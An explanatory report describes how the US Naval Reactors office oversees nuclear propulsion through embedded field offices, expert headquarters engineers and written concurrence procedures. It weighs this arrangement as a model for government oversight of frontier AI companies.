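# Naval Reactors as a model for overseeing frontier AI companies

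## What Naval Reactors is and why it is compared with AI oversight

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for every nuclear reactor that powers a US Navy ship. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it oversees each reactor from the first design to the disposal of the spent fuel. Its headquarters in Washington sets the technical requirements, and private companies do much of the work. Some headquarters staff are permanently stationed at the shipyards, laboratories and companies to monitor the work. Most of the technology is secret. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in the office because the companies that build the most capable AI systems also work largely out of public view on something that could do great harm, and governments are looking for ways to oversee them.

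### What a naval reactor does

A naval reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its fuel. Water under high pressure carries the heat away and boils a separate supply of water into steam, which turns the turbines that drive the ship and make its electricity. None of this needs air, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water for months. Older diesel-electric submarines had to surface or raise a snorkel to run their engines and recharge their batteries.

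The main danger comes from the fragments of the split atoms, or fission products, which are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the operators have shut the reactor down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel can melt and the fission products can escape into the ship, the sea or the harbour. The crew live a short walk from the reactor and have nowhere to go. The harbour may well be foreign, since US nuclear warships call at more than 150 ports abroad, according to the Department of Energy's official handbook, *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The plant must also withstand battle shock and rapid changes of power, and the crew must run it without a scientist or engineer from the laboratories on board. However, the engineers know fairly exactly what they have to prevent, and the handbook describes the reactors as small, relatively uncomplicated and stable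 enough to withstand ordinary disturbances before an operator intervenes.

### How Rickover built the office

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover of the Bureau of Ships, its ship-design organisation, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a few colleagues to learn reactor technology. The same year, Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build a reactor on its own. The AEC doubted that a nuclear submarine was practical in the near future.

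On 4 August 1948 the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch under Rickover, and by 1949 an agreement he had secured between the Navy and the AEC put him in charge of the work for both. The double post gave him leverage. Yang writes in *Rickover's Lessons*, an essay on what industrial policy can learn from the admiral, that if AEC officials refused Rickover something, he could answer that the Navy gave it priority, and if the Navy refused, he could say the same of the AEC.

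He used the position to hire companies to develop reactors. Westinghouse began work in 1949 on a reactor cooled by pressurised water, at what became the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh. In 1950 General Electric took on a rival design, cooled by liquid metal, at the Knolls laboratory in New York State. USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, got under way on 17 January 1955 with the water-cooled plant, and USS *Seawolf* followed in 1957 with the liquid-metal one. The water-cooled design worked better in service, and every later US nuclear warship has used it. Rickover also kept his own representatives in the shipyards and factories and required a written report from each of them every week.

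Many of Rickover's colleagues could not stand him. Even *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026), an official tribute by the head of the agency that now houses the office, describes him as "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry". Congress protected him. According to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), by a submarine officer who had worked with him, the Navy's engineers passed him over for admiral in the 1953 promotion list, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate then held up the whole list, and the secretary of the navy ordered a special board, which promoted him. This matters for proposals to copy the office, because its founder would have lost his job two years before *Nautilus* sailed if senators had not stepped in.

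Rickover ran the office until 1982, when he was 82. The AEC was abolished in the 1970s, and the office's civilian half moved to what became the Department of Energy. Since 2000 it has been part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's semi-autonomous agency responsible mainly for nuclear weapons. The naval half stayed where it was, and a single director still holds a position in each half. A 1982 executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, sets out the office's responsibilities. The current director told a Senate subcommittee that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, a practice that goes back to Rickover (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Much of the office's routine is plainly Rickover's, but it has run for more than forty years under other directors, so its achievement is hard to attribute entirely to his character.

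### Who does what today

The office directs a much larger enterprise, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (the Program). Headquarters engineers write the standards and specifications for the whole Program and make every major technical decision on design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training. Headquarters staff in field offices at the outlying sites monitor the work.

This central staff is small. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request sent to Congress in 2026, provides for the equivalent of 246 full-time federal employees, split between headquarters and the field office that oversees the laboratories. That count excludes people on the Navy's payroll. Salaries, training, travel and other running costs for the 246 come to about $72 million, or roughly 3 per cent of the $2.39 billion request. Most of the rest is for reactor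 development, spent fuel handling and new buildings. The Navy's own budget pays for the ships.

The Naval Nuclear Laboratory does the research and development at four sites that the government owns and a company runs under contract. Two of them, Bettis and Knolls, do only naval nuclear work and together employ nearly 8,000 people. A third, in West Milton, New York, has a working reactor plant on land, where engineers test new equipment and students learn to operate the reactor. At the fourth, in Idaho, staff take apart spent fuel to see how it aged. The operating company can change. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* reported that Fluor took over from Bechtel after an open competition, under contracts worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government exercises every option.

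Bechtel still handles the design, purchase and quality control of the major components through one of its companies, Bechtel Plant Machinery. Private manufacturers then make the components, and a heavy one takes four to eight years of machining, welding and testing. BWX Technologies, one of the manufacturers, has supplied more than 420 reactor cores over 70 years, according to Baird Maritime's *BWX Technologies secures $1.4b in naval nuclear propulsion contracts*.

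Two private shipyards build all the nuclear ships: Electric Boat in Groton, Connecticut, and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia. These two and four public yards, in Virginia, Maine, Washington State and Hawaii, overhaul, repair, refuel and decommission the ships. The six yards have about 70,000 employees, according to the official handbook. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* page still lists an older figure of 50,000.

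The last part of the system is the crew. Future operators spend 24 weeks at the Navy's Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina, then another 24 weeks training on a real plant, either aboard a moored training ship or at the West Milton site. They must qualify on a working reactor before going to sea as operators, and again on their own ship. Officers must take an examination set by headquarters before they can serve as a ship's engineer.

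At the end of 2024 the Program was operating 97 reactors. The 2026 budget request lists 96, in 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers and three research and training platforms. The office reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Private companies do a large share of the Program's work, but the government owns the laboratories and buys all the ships.

### Frontier AI companies and the work that outsiders cannot see

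Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model gets its abilities from training, in which engineers feed huge amounts of text and other data, and later a long series of practice tasks, through a network of adjustable numbers until the network performs well. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file that a thief could copy.

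The public first sees a model when it is released. By then the developer has chosen the training data and practice tasks, tested the model for dangerous abilities, decided which results to publish, and perhaps used the model in its own research. Outsiders see little of this. Companies want to keep their methods from competitors, and they also have a legitimate security reason for secrecy, because stolen weights or instructions for producing a dangerous ability would help people who want to do harm.

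But much of the risk may arise in that hidden period. Leicht argues in *Send them in* that many of the gravest dangers come from decisions inside the company, such as how to set up a training run, so the time for government to act could come long before release. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper similarly proposes rules for the developer's activities as a whole, because some hazards, such as careless handling of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider, are not properties of any particular model.

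Governments have little experience of this position. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that private companies were developing powerful AI with very little government oversight, whereas the state had been deeply involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration. Washington has since become more active. By August 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified, and three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. But a hold on release comes at the end of the process, and officials do not learn from it what happened during training or what the company is doing with a model it has chosen not to release.

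Hence the interest in a different arrangement. Could expert officials, stationed inside the firms but answerable to the government, oversee a technology that is both secret and dangerous? Naval Reactors has done something of the sort for more than seventy-five years, and its way of doing it has four ingredients:

- presence on site, day in and day out, where the work happens;
- technical expertise, enough to dispute a design with the people who drew it;
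- direct authority, so that a contractor cannot note an objection and carry on regardless;
- secrecy, which the overseers share with those they oversee, and which keeps almost everyone else from checking either.

Placing inspectors inside AI companies would not be enough on its own, though it is the easiest part of the Naval Reactors model to copy. Inspectors who cannot read the training code will see only what the company chooses to show them, and without the power to stop work, even those who can read it can only advise. Secrecy makes inside overseers more necessary, because nobody outside can do their job, but it also makes it harder to find out whether they are doing it well.

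### Who has proposed Rickover's office as a model for AI

Writing about AI mentions Rickover fairly often, but usually on questions other than how to oversee AI companies. The most detailed proposal, War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, concerns the Navy's own AI. Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, objected that no single officer was responsible for getting AI-enabled combat systems into the fleet. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to appoint one, with control over the new organisation's structure, training and personnel. They also wanted that officer to have a second source of authority outside the Navy, as Rickover had in the AEC, and suggested the Pentagon's newly created Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. McLemore and Jimenez insisted that accountable military personnel should oversee AI weapons, rather than the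 companies that build them, but they cited Rickover mainly for getting a new machine to sea in under eight years.

The same is true of the "Rickover Plan" for sovereign AI that Mike Hewitt, chief executive of IP3 Corporation, put forward in May 2026. Hermann (2026), in *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission*, summarises the plan as a call for long-term national investment in computing, energy, chips and skilled workers. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a forum post, comes closer to safety when it suggests that the training programmes descended from Rickover's may be worth studying. That is advice to the companies about their own staff, and they could follow it without a government office.

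Other writers draw on nuclear precedents other than Naval Reactors. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants releases of frontier models to have layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, looks to the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Rickover's method. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, found the work on domestic safety rules quite optimistic about building on nuclear precedents, including deep technical expertise within the regulator. But Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

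*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is the proposal closest in substance to Naval Reactors, though it does not mention Rickover. It would embed a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models while the work is under way. It cites the supervision of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants as precedents, and also points to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The examiners would test whether a company's safeguards match the risk of its model, and would stay out of business decisions. Rickover's engineers had broader authority because they also decided how the contractor should build the reactor.

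## Field offices at shipyards, laboratories and contractors

Naval Reactors' field office staff work at the same sites as the people they watch but report to headquarters in Washington. This is embedded oversight, in which overseers work inside an organisation but answer to someone outside it.

### How embedded overseers differ from auditors, quality staff and liaison officers

Like a field office, a visiting auditor answers to an outsider, but the auditor stays only a few days, and the site usually has time to tidy up first. A company's own quality department is there all year and may know the work better than anyone. However, its head reports to a manager who also has to meet a schedule and control costs. A customer's liaison officer works on site for an outsider, but mainly to keep the customer informed and the order moving. An officer who objects to what the company is doing can usually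 only pass the complaint on.

Embedded overseers can drift into these other roles. They may come to think like a yard's staff if they spend a whole career there, and they are only liaison officers if they cannot make the company change anything. So it matters who assigns them, who receives their reports and what they can require.

Bettis and Knolls also each have safety committees, whose members are independent of the engineers doing the work but, unlike the field office, report to the laboratory's general manager. According to NASA (2003), which studied the Program together with the Navy, these committees comment on technical proposals but cannot approve or reject them, and the general manager settles any disagreement.

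### Staff and reporting lines

The fullest public count of field staff, by NASA, is more than twenty years old. It lists about 380 people at Naval Reactors headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in the field. About 70 worked at each of the two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each of the six shipyards, with others at training sites and contractors' plants. A Naval Reactors official verified this description before publication, so it is a good guide to how the office intends to work but a weaker guide to how well it works.

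The two laboratories then employed about 5,500 people, with about one overseer for every 40 employees. The shipyards had far fewer overseers for their size. At today's total of about 70,000 shipyard workers, offices of 6 to 20 people each would give one overseer for every 600 to 1,900 workers, though many of those workers never touch a reactor plant. The laboratories have more overseers for their size partly because their field offices also administer the government's contract with the operating company.

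Newer figures are incomplete. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), Naval Reactors' own account of worker safety, confirms that every laboratory and training site it covers still has a field office reporting directly to headquarters, but it gives no headcount. The latest budget request lists 246 employees but excludes those on the Navy's payroll, so that number is not comparable with NASA's 620. The laboratories' workforce has meanwhile passed 8,000, and it is unclear whether the field offices have grown with it.

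The head of a field office is normally a senior person from headquarters, and often returns there to a top management or technical post. This gives the head a reason to care more about the director's opinion than the contractor's. It also means that some of the people running headquarters have spent years watching how a laboratory or shipyard carries out its instructions. At the shipyards and training reactors, most of the other field staff are naval officers who earlier served as enlisted reactor operators.

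By 2003 Rickover's weekly reports from the field had become fortnightly. The heads of the field offices and their technical assistants each wrote to the director, and the heads also spoke with the director privately at least that often. The general managers of the prime contractors did the same. The director had two regular accounts of each laboratory, one from the company that ran it and one from the field office that oversaw it, so either took a risk by leaving out something the other might mention. According to NASA, whoever wrote a letter also had to discuss its subject with the responsible engineers at headquarters, so those engineers knew about the problem too.

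Workers at the laboratories and training sites can also take a safety concern to the field office without going through their managers first, according to Mueller and colleagues. A visiting audit team can invite complaints too, but workers can raise them only during the week of the visit.

### The inspection routine

The most detailed independent description of the routine comes from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1991). A House subcommittee chairman asked for an investigation after hearing allegations of radiation overexposure, unsafe reactor design and careless handling of asbestos, mainly at Knolls. GAO investigated for about fourteen months, with full access to the Program's records, and wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees asking for information.

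From January 1988 to December 1990, the two laboratory field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work, or about six a week between them. Field staff at Knolls also made daily inspections. Each week they spent three hours observing at two of the prototypes, the working reactor plants on land that the Navy used for training. Some of these visits were unannounced and could fall on any of the three daily shifts. If the visitors needed to review documents, they gave half a day's notice so that plant staff could collect them. Once a quarter, the field staff monitored the prototypes for 36 consecutive hours, concentrating on operations, training, maintenance, or chemical and radiation controls.

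This inspection is extensive but still only a sample. A prototype that had a three-hour visit every week and a 36-hour watch every quarter would have been observed this way for about 75 of the quarter's 2,184 hours, or about 3 per cent. For most of the remaining time, the field office relied on daily rounds, records and the contractor's own inspectors. The unannounced visits helped because a night shift could not rule out an inspection.

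The contractors did a lot of their own checking. At the Idaho site, GAO asked for a list of every radiological deficiency found in one month of 1989. There were 199, nearly all minor and all corrected. Headquarters also did 28 formal audits of Knolls and Bettis in just under three years, with teams of 4 to 20 senior people. Each prototype had a reactor safety examination every two years, in which examiners questioned the operators, ran emergency drills and inspected the equipment.

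The visiting teams from headquarters work closely with the resident staff. Before an evaluation, the site has to write an honest assessment of its own weaknesses, and the field office writes a separate one. The team compares both with what it finds, and criticises the site's managers for any problem they missed. NASA contrasted these teams with the "auditor with a checklist", who may not understand the requirements on the list. Naval Reactors expects the engineer responsible for a requirement to join audits and see how people apply it.

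Naval Reactors also inspects private shipyards. In June 2018 specialists from its headquarters and the local field office spent a week at Electric Boat, inspecting work sites, watching jobs in progress and interviewing employees. Spadafora (2018), the yard's director of radiological controls, told employees that the team had criticised weak areas but judged the nuclear work satisfactory, and had extended the yard's authorisation to do it.

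Most suppliers are too small or too scattered to have a field office. For the critical ones (30 to 35 in 2003), Naval Reactors borrows inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, the Pentagon body that monitors defence contractors. It chooses each inspector individually for their knowledge and experience. The inspectors take technical direction from Naval Reactors, through a field office, rather than from their own agency's headquarters.

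### From a missing dosimeter to a closed file

In the Program's reports, GAO found that a worker had entered a reactor space during routine maintenance without a pocket dosimeter, a pencil-sized tube that shows the wearer how much radiation he has received. He was wearing his main dosimeter, which showed no exposure. But the laboratories normally read the main dosimeters only once a month, whereas a worker who checks his pocket dosimeter can notice unexpected radiation and leave.

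Suppose that someone from the field office had spotted the missing device. The normal procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The field office representative raises the matter with the site's managers on the spot. If the work is unsafe, the representative can stop it.
2. The representative fills out a deficiency report. The manager responsible for the work has one week to reply and say how he or she will correct the problem.
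3. The people involved meet quickly for a critique, which establishes what happened and does not assign blame. They look for causes under four headings: procedures, material, personnel and design. The worker may simply have forgotten the dosimeter, or the instructions for entering the space may have failed to mention it.
4. Because the worker broke a procedure at a reactor, the contractor also writes an incident report. Contractor and Naval Reactors officials both review it and agree on what will prevent a repeat.
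5. Other sites receive the report in case they have the same weakness. The field office checks that the contractor has made the correction, and the report stays open until then.

The one-week deadline is for an answer, and the repair may take longer. A manager cannot outwait the field office, which will still be there the following week. A visiting auditor would have to follow up by letter or return.

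By July 1990 the nine prototypes had produced more than 12,000 incident reports over 247 reactor-years, or roughly one a week for each reactor. GAO read more than 1,700 of them and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes by students. In one case, a student who was supposed to clean some fuses pulled out the wrong ones, the reactor shut itself down as designed, and the student was given more training.

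### Why the Program pursues small faults

The Program sorts its problems into a pyramid. Deficiencies, such as a skipped step in a procedure, form the base. Above them are near misses, then incidents, with a reactor accident at the top. The idea comes from H. W. Heinrich, a writer on industrial accidents, and the Program uses it to decide who must deal with a problem. After an incident, the ship's commanding officer or the head of the site has to write directly to the director. A near miss typically gets a formal management review, and headquarters joins some of these. Local managers handle most deficiencies, though the director can take up any that look interesting.

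Future commanding officers learn the reasoning in two lectures. One instructor talks about megacuries, the enormous quantities of radioactivity that a serious accident could release. Another talks about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. NASA summarises the lesson as worrying about the picocuries to prevent the megacurie problems.

There are two good arguments for this. A reactor has several layers of protection, including automatic controls, spare equipment and trained operators, and a serious accident generally requires several of them to fail together. A minor fault may show that one layer is weaker than the engineers thought, and they can repair it while the others still work. The other argument is that an organisation that has had no reactor accidents has only smaller events of its own to learn from.

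But a count of small faults is hard to interpret on its own. The 199 deficiencies in Idaho could have meant sloppy work or thorough inspectors. GAO looked at what the faults were and whether the site had fixed them, and concluded that the count reflected thoroughness. A company that wanted to look safe could also lower its count by inspecting less carefully, which is a good reason to have inspectors who do not work for the company.

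Recent figures show a similar difficulty. Naval Reactors counts workplace near misses that could have caused serious injury, such as a long fall or work on live electrical equipment without the required precautions. Its laboratories and training sites had between 36 and 39 a year from 2021 to 2024, and 51 in 2025. Yet the rate of recorded injuries rose only from 0.70 to 0.73 per 200,000 hours of work. This does not refute the pyramid, because the two figures partly measure different things. Mueller and colleagues attribute much of the rise in injuries to fitness training by security staff, while most of the near misses involving work at height came from subcontractors on building projects. The figures do suggest that the base of the pyramid is a poor guide to the next level up when different activities are counted together.

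Resident inspectors also miss things. Over three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos under Knolls' direction at its West Milton site worked in air that exceeded the federal exposure limit, although the site had field office staff. A Naval Reactors board found basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned, carried out and controlled asbestos work. Knolls then rebuilt its procedures to resemble the Program's radiation controls as closely as possible. GAO found only one such serious asbestos lapse in twenty years, but it suggests that overseers may watch the hazard they know best and miss a more ordinary one.

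### A second government office in the same shipyards

It is hard to tell from Naval Reactors alone how much the field offices contribute, because they always operate alongside expert headquarters engineers and strong authority. The two private nuclear shipyards allow a partial comparison, because each also has a resident office of the Supervisor of Shipbuilding. That office oversees the construction contract for the whole ship, while Naval Reactors is separately responsible for the nuclear propulsion plant. Both organisations are part of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

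The Supervisors also cover yards that build conventional ships. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2022), which examined 12 recently delivered ships, their staff make tens of thousands of observations during the construction of each ship. They inspect finished work, watch the shipbuilder follow procedures, issue formal requests for correction, and monitor the company's accounting and purchasing systems. Even so, GAO found in 2018 that the first ships of six Navy programmes arrived between six months and six years late, with cost growth as high as 154 per cent.

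One difference is who the staff answer to. The official who leads a Supervisor's project office is also the on-site representative of the programme manager, who is responsible for buying the ship. Under NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2021), this official reports directly to the programme manager and only administratively to the Supervisor, and must balance the needs of both. The chief engineer at the waterfront answers partly to another directorate. At the time of GAO's review, a Supervisor's opinion on whether a ship was ready had to pass through several layers before it reached the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, who approves delivery. By contrast, the head of a Naval Reactors field office could raise a problem privately with the director within two weeks.

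The Supervisors also become involved late in the important decisions. Their formal role begins after the Navy has awarded the contract. Before that, other officials tend to consult them on matters such as labour rates and whether the yard will provide office space and telephones. In 2010 NAVSEA wrote a quality standard that would have required shipbuilders to answer a request for correction within 21 days, or 7 if it concerned safety. Naval Reactors' one-week deadline was already routine in 1991. GAO found that none of the 12 ships' contracts included the NAVSEA standard. Nine had no requirement for a timely answer, and three had only a partial one.

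The Supervisors can put only limited financial pressure on a shipbuilder. They can withhold part of a payment when work is unfinished or defective, but by delivery the Navy has paid for most of the ship. Under the fixed-price contracts that GAO examined, the minimum the Navy kept back was only 0.75 to 1.5 per cent of the contract value. Quality bonuses were not much more effective. One shipbuilder could earn $3 million for delivering a ship on time with few open faults, but the ship it delivered had 1,701. It lost more than 80 per cent of the bonus, a small sum compared with the price of a warship.

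The Navy can also accept a known fault. It granted 50 waivers that let five of the 12 ships start acceptance trials with known problems or unfinished work. There were another 59 waivers at delivery, also across five ships, although officials could not confirm that 18 of these had received final approval. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* accounted for 36 of the 59. Its weapons elevators, which carry bombs and missiles up to the flight deck, had waivers when the Navy accepted the ship in May 2017. The Navy did not declare all 11 elevators complete until December 2021.

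In most cases, the overseers had noticed the problems. The Navy's independent inspectors told GAO that the faults they found during trials were generally no surprise, because the Supervisors' staff had already done extensive checks. But the staff could not make the shipbuilder finish the work, and their superiors sometimes preferred an incomplete ship to a late one. That preference can be sensible, since a ship that stays in the yard costs money and may delay the next one.

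This is strong evidence that putting knowledgeable people on site is not enough by itself. It is much weaker evidence about why Naval Reactors gets its results, because the two offices have different jobs. A Supervisor deals with everything from radar to paint, under pressure to control costs and deliver on time, while Naval Reactors concentrates on one kind of machinery that it has developed over decades. GAO measured delays, costs and unfinished work, such as a missing elevator, which are very different failures from a reactor accident. It did not compare how the reactor plants in the same ships had done on those measures.

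Results varied widely even among the Supervisors' ships. The *Ford*, the first carrier of a new class, and one destroyer from the small and unusual *Zumwalt* class accounted for 44 of the 50 waivers for trials. Two destroyers of an older, established design had none, and the two nuclear submarines had two each, not counting some standing waivers for their whole class. The novelty of a design probably matters a great deal, whoever oversees the work. The comparison also doesn't show that the Supervisors achieve nothing, since there is no similar shipyard without them.

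The Navy has begun to give the Supervisors more of a say. In December 2021, Congress passed a law creating a senior post dedicated to them, and in July 2026 the Navy issued new guiding principles for their work. The Supervisors must now certify that a ship is ready when they recommend delivery, and they may offer advice before the Navy awards a contract. But as of August 2026, the page tracking the recommendations in GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2022) still listed the one on consistent quality requirements in shipbuilding contracts as open, sixteen years after NAVSEA wrote the standard.

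## Expert staff and how technical decisions are made

A field office can check whether a shipyard has followed its instructions, but engineers at headquarters judge whether those instructions are right. Engineers made up about four-fifths of the headquarters staff in 2003. An inspector can confirm from a signed form that the yard tested a pump, while an engineer who understands the pump can also judge whether the test would have caught a dangerous fault.

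In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn, a former engineer at the office, calls this engineering judgement "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" that the Department of Energy exercised over its other contractors. Krahn explains that officials who know less than the contractor have to rely on its proposals and may not notice that its engineering is getting worse. Naval Reactors therefore wants its own engineers to be as good as the best at the laboratories.

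The headquarters engineers do not redo all the laboratories' work. The laboratories had far more scientists and engineers in 2003, and NASA found that headquarters did not normally go through their calculations in depth. The headquarters engineers mainly needed to know which results to doubt, and headquarters could ask one laboratory to review the other's documents when it wanted a full check.

### Selection and training

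Rickover first took his engineers from the Navy, which expected its officers to change jobs every three or four years. He thought nobody could master nuclear engineering in that time. Officers who stayed longer damaged their chances of promotion, so they resigned from the Navy and stayed with him as civilians, or left his office. In 1957 he began asking professors of naval science at the best universities for their top students. They sent about two dozen in the first year, and he took 19 or 20. After that the office trained nearly all its own staff and refused almost everyone with experience elsewhere. Duncan mentions only three exceptions: a physicist from a contractor, a lawyer and a combat veteran from the State Department.

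By 2003 a candidate for headquarters needed the right technical courses and good grades, and then had four interviews, three with senior staff and one with the director. The interviewers had no set questions. According to Krahn, they might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, then move on to world affairs or hobbies. They valued intelligence, forcefulness and common sense most. Forcefulness is useful because a junior engineer may soon have to tell a company's senior designer that a design is wrong.

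It is less clear that the director's own interview improves the choice. In Duncan's account, Rickover interviewed future ship's officers to find out whether they could think quickly and answer honestly. If a candidate stubbornly defended an illogical answer, Rickover sent him to another room to reconsider. But the submarine officer who wrote the book's foreword thought Rickover was mainly asserting his dominance. The staff had already screened the candidates, who had also received some quiet coaching, and the officer thought those Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, the earlier screening and later training probably account for most of the officers' quality.

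People who join headquarters commit to five years. They spend the first six to twelve months working there and taking an introductory course from senior staff. Then they go to the Bettis Reactor Engineering School for six months. Around 1980 its course had more than 560 hours of classes, with two hours of private study for each hour of lectures. For their final project, students in Krahn's time designed a reactor core to a given specification. They had to show that it would shut down safely even if one of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the reaction, stuck outside the core. Afterwards they worked shifts at a prototype reactor for three weeks and spent two weeks in a shipyard.

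At headquarters, a junior engineer has to earn "signature authority", the right to approve proposals on the office's behalf. After five years, the office offers its best engineers the chance to stay, either as naval officers or as civil servants. Many have accepted. When Rickover left in 1982, the hundred most senior people had been in the Program for an average of 15 years, and the heads of its technical divisions for about 20. Even so, Duncan says Rickover never had engineers to spare.

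An office that recruits nearly everyone straight from university may become too attached to its own methods. Critics accused Naval Reactors of blocking alternatives to the pressurised-water reactor, especially a smaller and cheaper one. Duncan replies that the office and its laboratories had studied the main alternatives at length and had sent one to sea in the submarine *Seawolf*. Other navies and most civilian power programmes, whose engineers Rickover had not trained, also chose pressurised water, which is better evidence that the choice was sound.

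### Rickover's management principles

Rickover doubted that anyone could learn management by reading about it, but he reluctantly agreed to write an article on it for a government magazine in 1979. Yang reprints it in full in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. The article lists nine principles. Managers should treat a job as their own and expect to stay in it, accept personal responsibility, attend to detail, set priorities, find out directly what is going on, and work hard. They should also have their work checked by an independent source, put decisions in writing, and face the facts when a project is failing.

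Duncan, generally an admirer, found the article uninspiring because it told managers what to do but not how to do it. Rickover thought the answer was to find and train the right people. In 1958 he told a Senate subcommittee that organisation was the easiest part of a programme and that the hard part was finding someone to lead it. He thought that no more than about fifteen Americans could run a large research project. Lyndon Johnson, the chairman, agreed that people mattered but doubted that they could work effectively without good organisation. The office has operated for decades without Rickover, which suggests that Johnson was at least partly right.

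Two of the principles are in tension. Rickover wanted managers to feel that they owned their work, but he warned that a manager who has put years into a project may become possessive and fail to see that it is going wrong, which is a good reason to have someone else check it. Yet he also distrusted committees, since in his view "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". The office tries to satisfy both concerns by making one engineer responsible for each decision and requiring engineers from every affected field to examine it.

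### How headquarters would decide on a new valve seal

This example follows the procedure NASA described in 2003, though the valve and its problem are invented. Submarine crews report that the seal around the stem of a coolant valve is wearing out too quickly. Bettis wants to replace the seal with one made of a new material.

The laboratory has to reach its own conclusion before it approaches headquarters, which wants an independent opinion. Its managers may not ask in advance what answer headquarters would like. Specialists in all the related fields review the proposal. One of them, a materials engineer, fears that years of radiation will harden the new seal and make the valve slow to close. Bettis decides to recommend the change anyway, but its letter must include her objection and explain why the laboratory did not accept it. Since the objection concerns reactor safety, the laboratory's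 general manager must also discuss it. Bettis sends copies of the letter to headquarters and to the other laboratory, Knolls.

The letter then reaches the headquarters engineer responsible for the valve. She may be fairly young, and she asks other sections for comments, talks to more experienced colleagues and sends questions to Bettis. She decides to approve the seal and writes the reply. She must then circulate the reply for concurrence, which is the written agreement of every affected technical section.

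She draws up two lists for this, one of those who must concur and one of those who only receive a copy. The first would probably include the sections for fluid systems, materials and reactor safety, and the project officer for that class of submarine. Anyone who gets a copy can ask her to add someone she should have included.

The director receives a copy at the same time, traditionally on pink paper. In Rickover's day no section head could intercept or change a "pink", so Rickover could read what a junior engineer had written before anyone senior edited it. The director can put the letter on hold, and usually discusses it with the author and her section head before clearing it to go out.

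Each reviewer has to consider both whether the change is sound in their own field and whether it is a good idea overall. In this case, the headquarters materials engineer agrees with the objection from Bettis and refuses to concur. He and the author try to resolve the disagreement, and then their section heads try. When that fails, he writes a dissent and the two sides take it to the director, who can decide or ask for more evidence.

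The director asks Knolls to expose some of the seals to many years' worth of radiation, and the seals harden after the equivalent of twelve years. The author rewrites her reply to approve the new seal on condition that crews replace it every eight years. Because the decision has changed, she must return to everyone who has concurred, or circulate the letter again with another pink copy. The new schedule also changes the crews' procedures, so a section that includes serving operators on shore duty has to agree. Even after the letter goes out, headquarters expects Bettis and the shipyards to object if they find a technical fault in it.

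Naval Reactors handles technical decisions in writing, and in 2003 it did not allow official actions by email. A ship with an urgent problem can get an answer by telephone, but according to Krahn the office confirms it in writing within 24 hours. The files let later engineers find out why the office made a choice. This helps address Rickover's complaint that young engineers too often proposed changing a rule without knowing the reason for it.

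The process takes time, and some of Rickover's staff wanted quicker decisions. To limit delays, he read a summary each morning of how many letters were unanswered and who was responsible for them. The process is also better at examining a specific proposal than at noticing a problem that nobody has written a letter about. Duncan describes a series of minor problems, some of which everyone knew about. An investigation found that they had become serious because a manager was struggling with the work. Neither the field representatives nor the headquarters engineers had recognized that the problems were connected.

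### Why the safety section has no veto

In 2003, one of the 25 section heads who reported to the director ran Reactor Safety and Analysis. This section works out what would happen in unlikely but severe failures, such as a surge in power or a loss of cooling. It also tracks safety problems at commercial reactors, because naval plants may use similar parts. Its head is not responsible for any particular system or ship and so has less reason to trade safety for lower cost.

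But the safety section cannot forbid a change. If it refuses to concur, the dispute goes to the director, as the materials engineer's did in the example. Every other section can force a decision by the director in the same way.

Naval Reactors wants each engineer to be responsible for the safety of their own work. If a safety department had the final say, an engineer designing a valve might pass on a doubtful design and assume the department would catch any mistake. The department would know less about the valve than the engineer did and could easily miss the mistake. It might also object only after the design was finished, when changes were expensive. NASA saw a similar problem for project managers, because each additional person with a veto reduces the manager's authority and therefore the manager's accountability.

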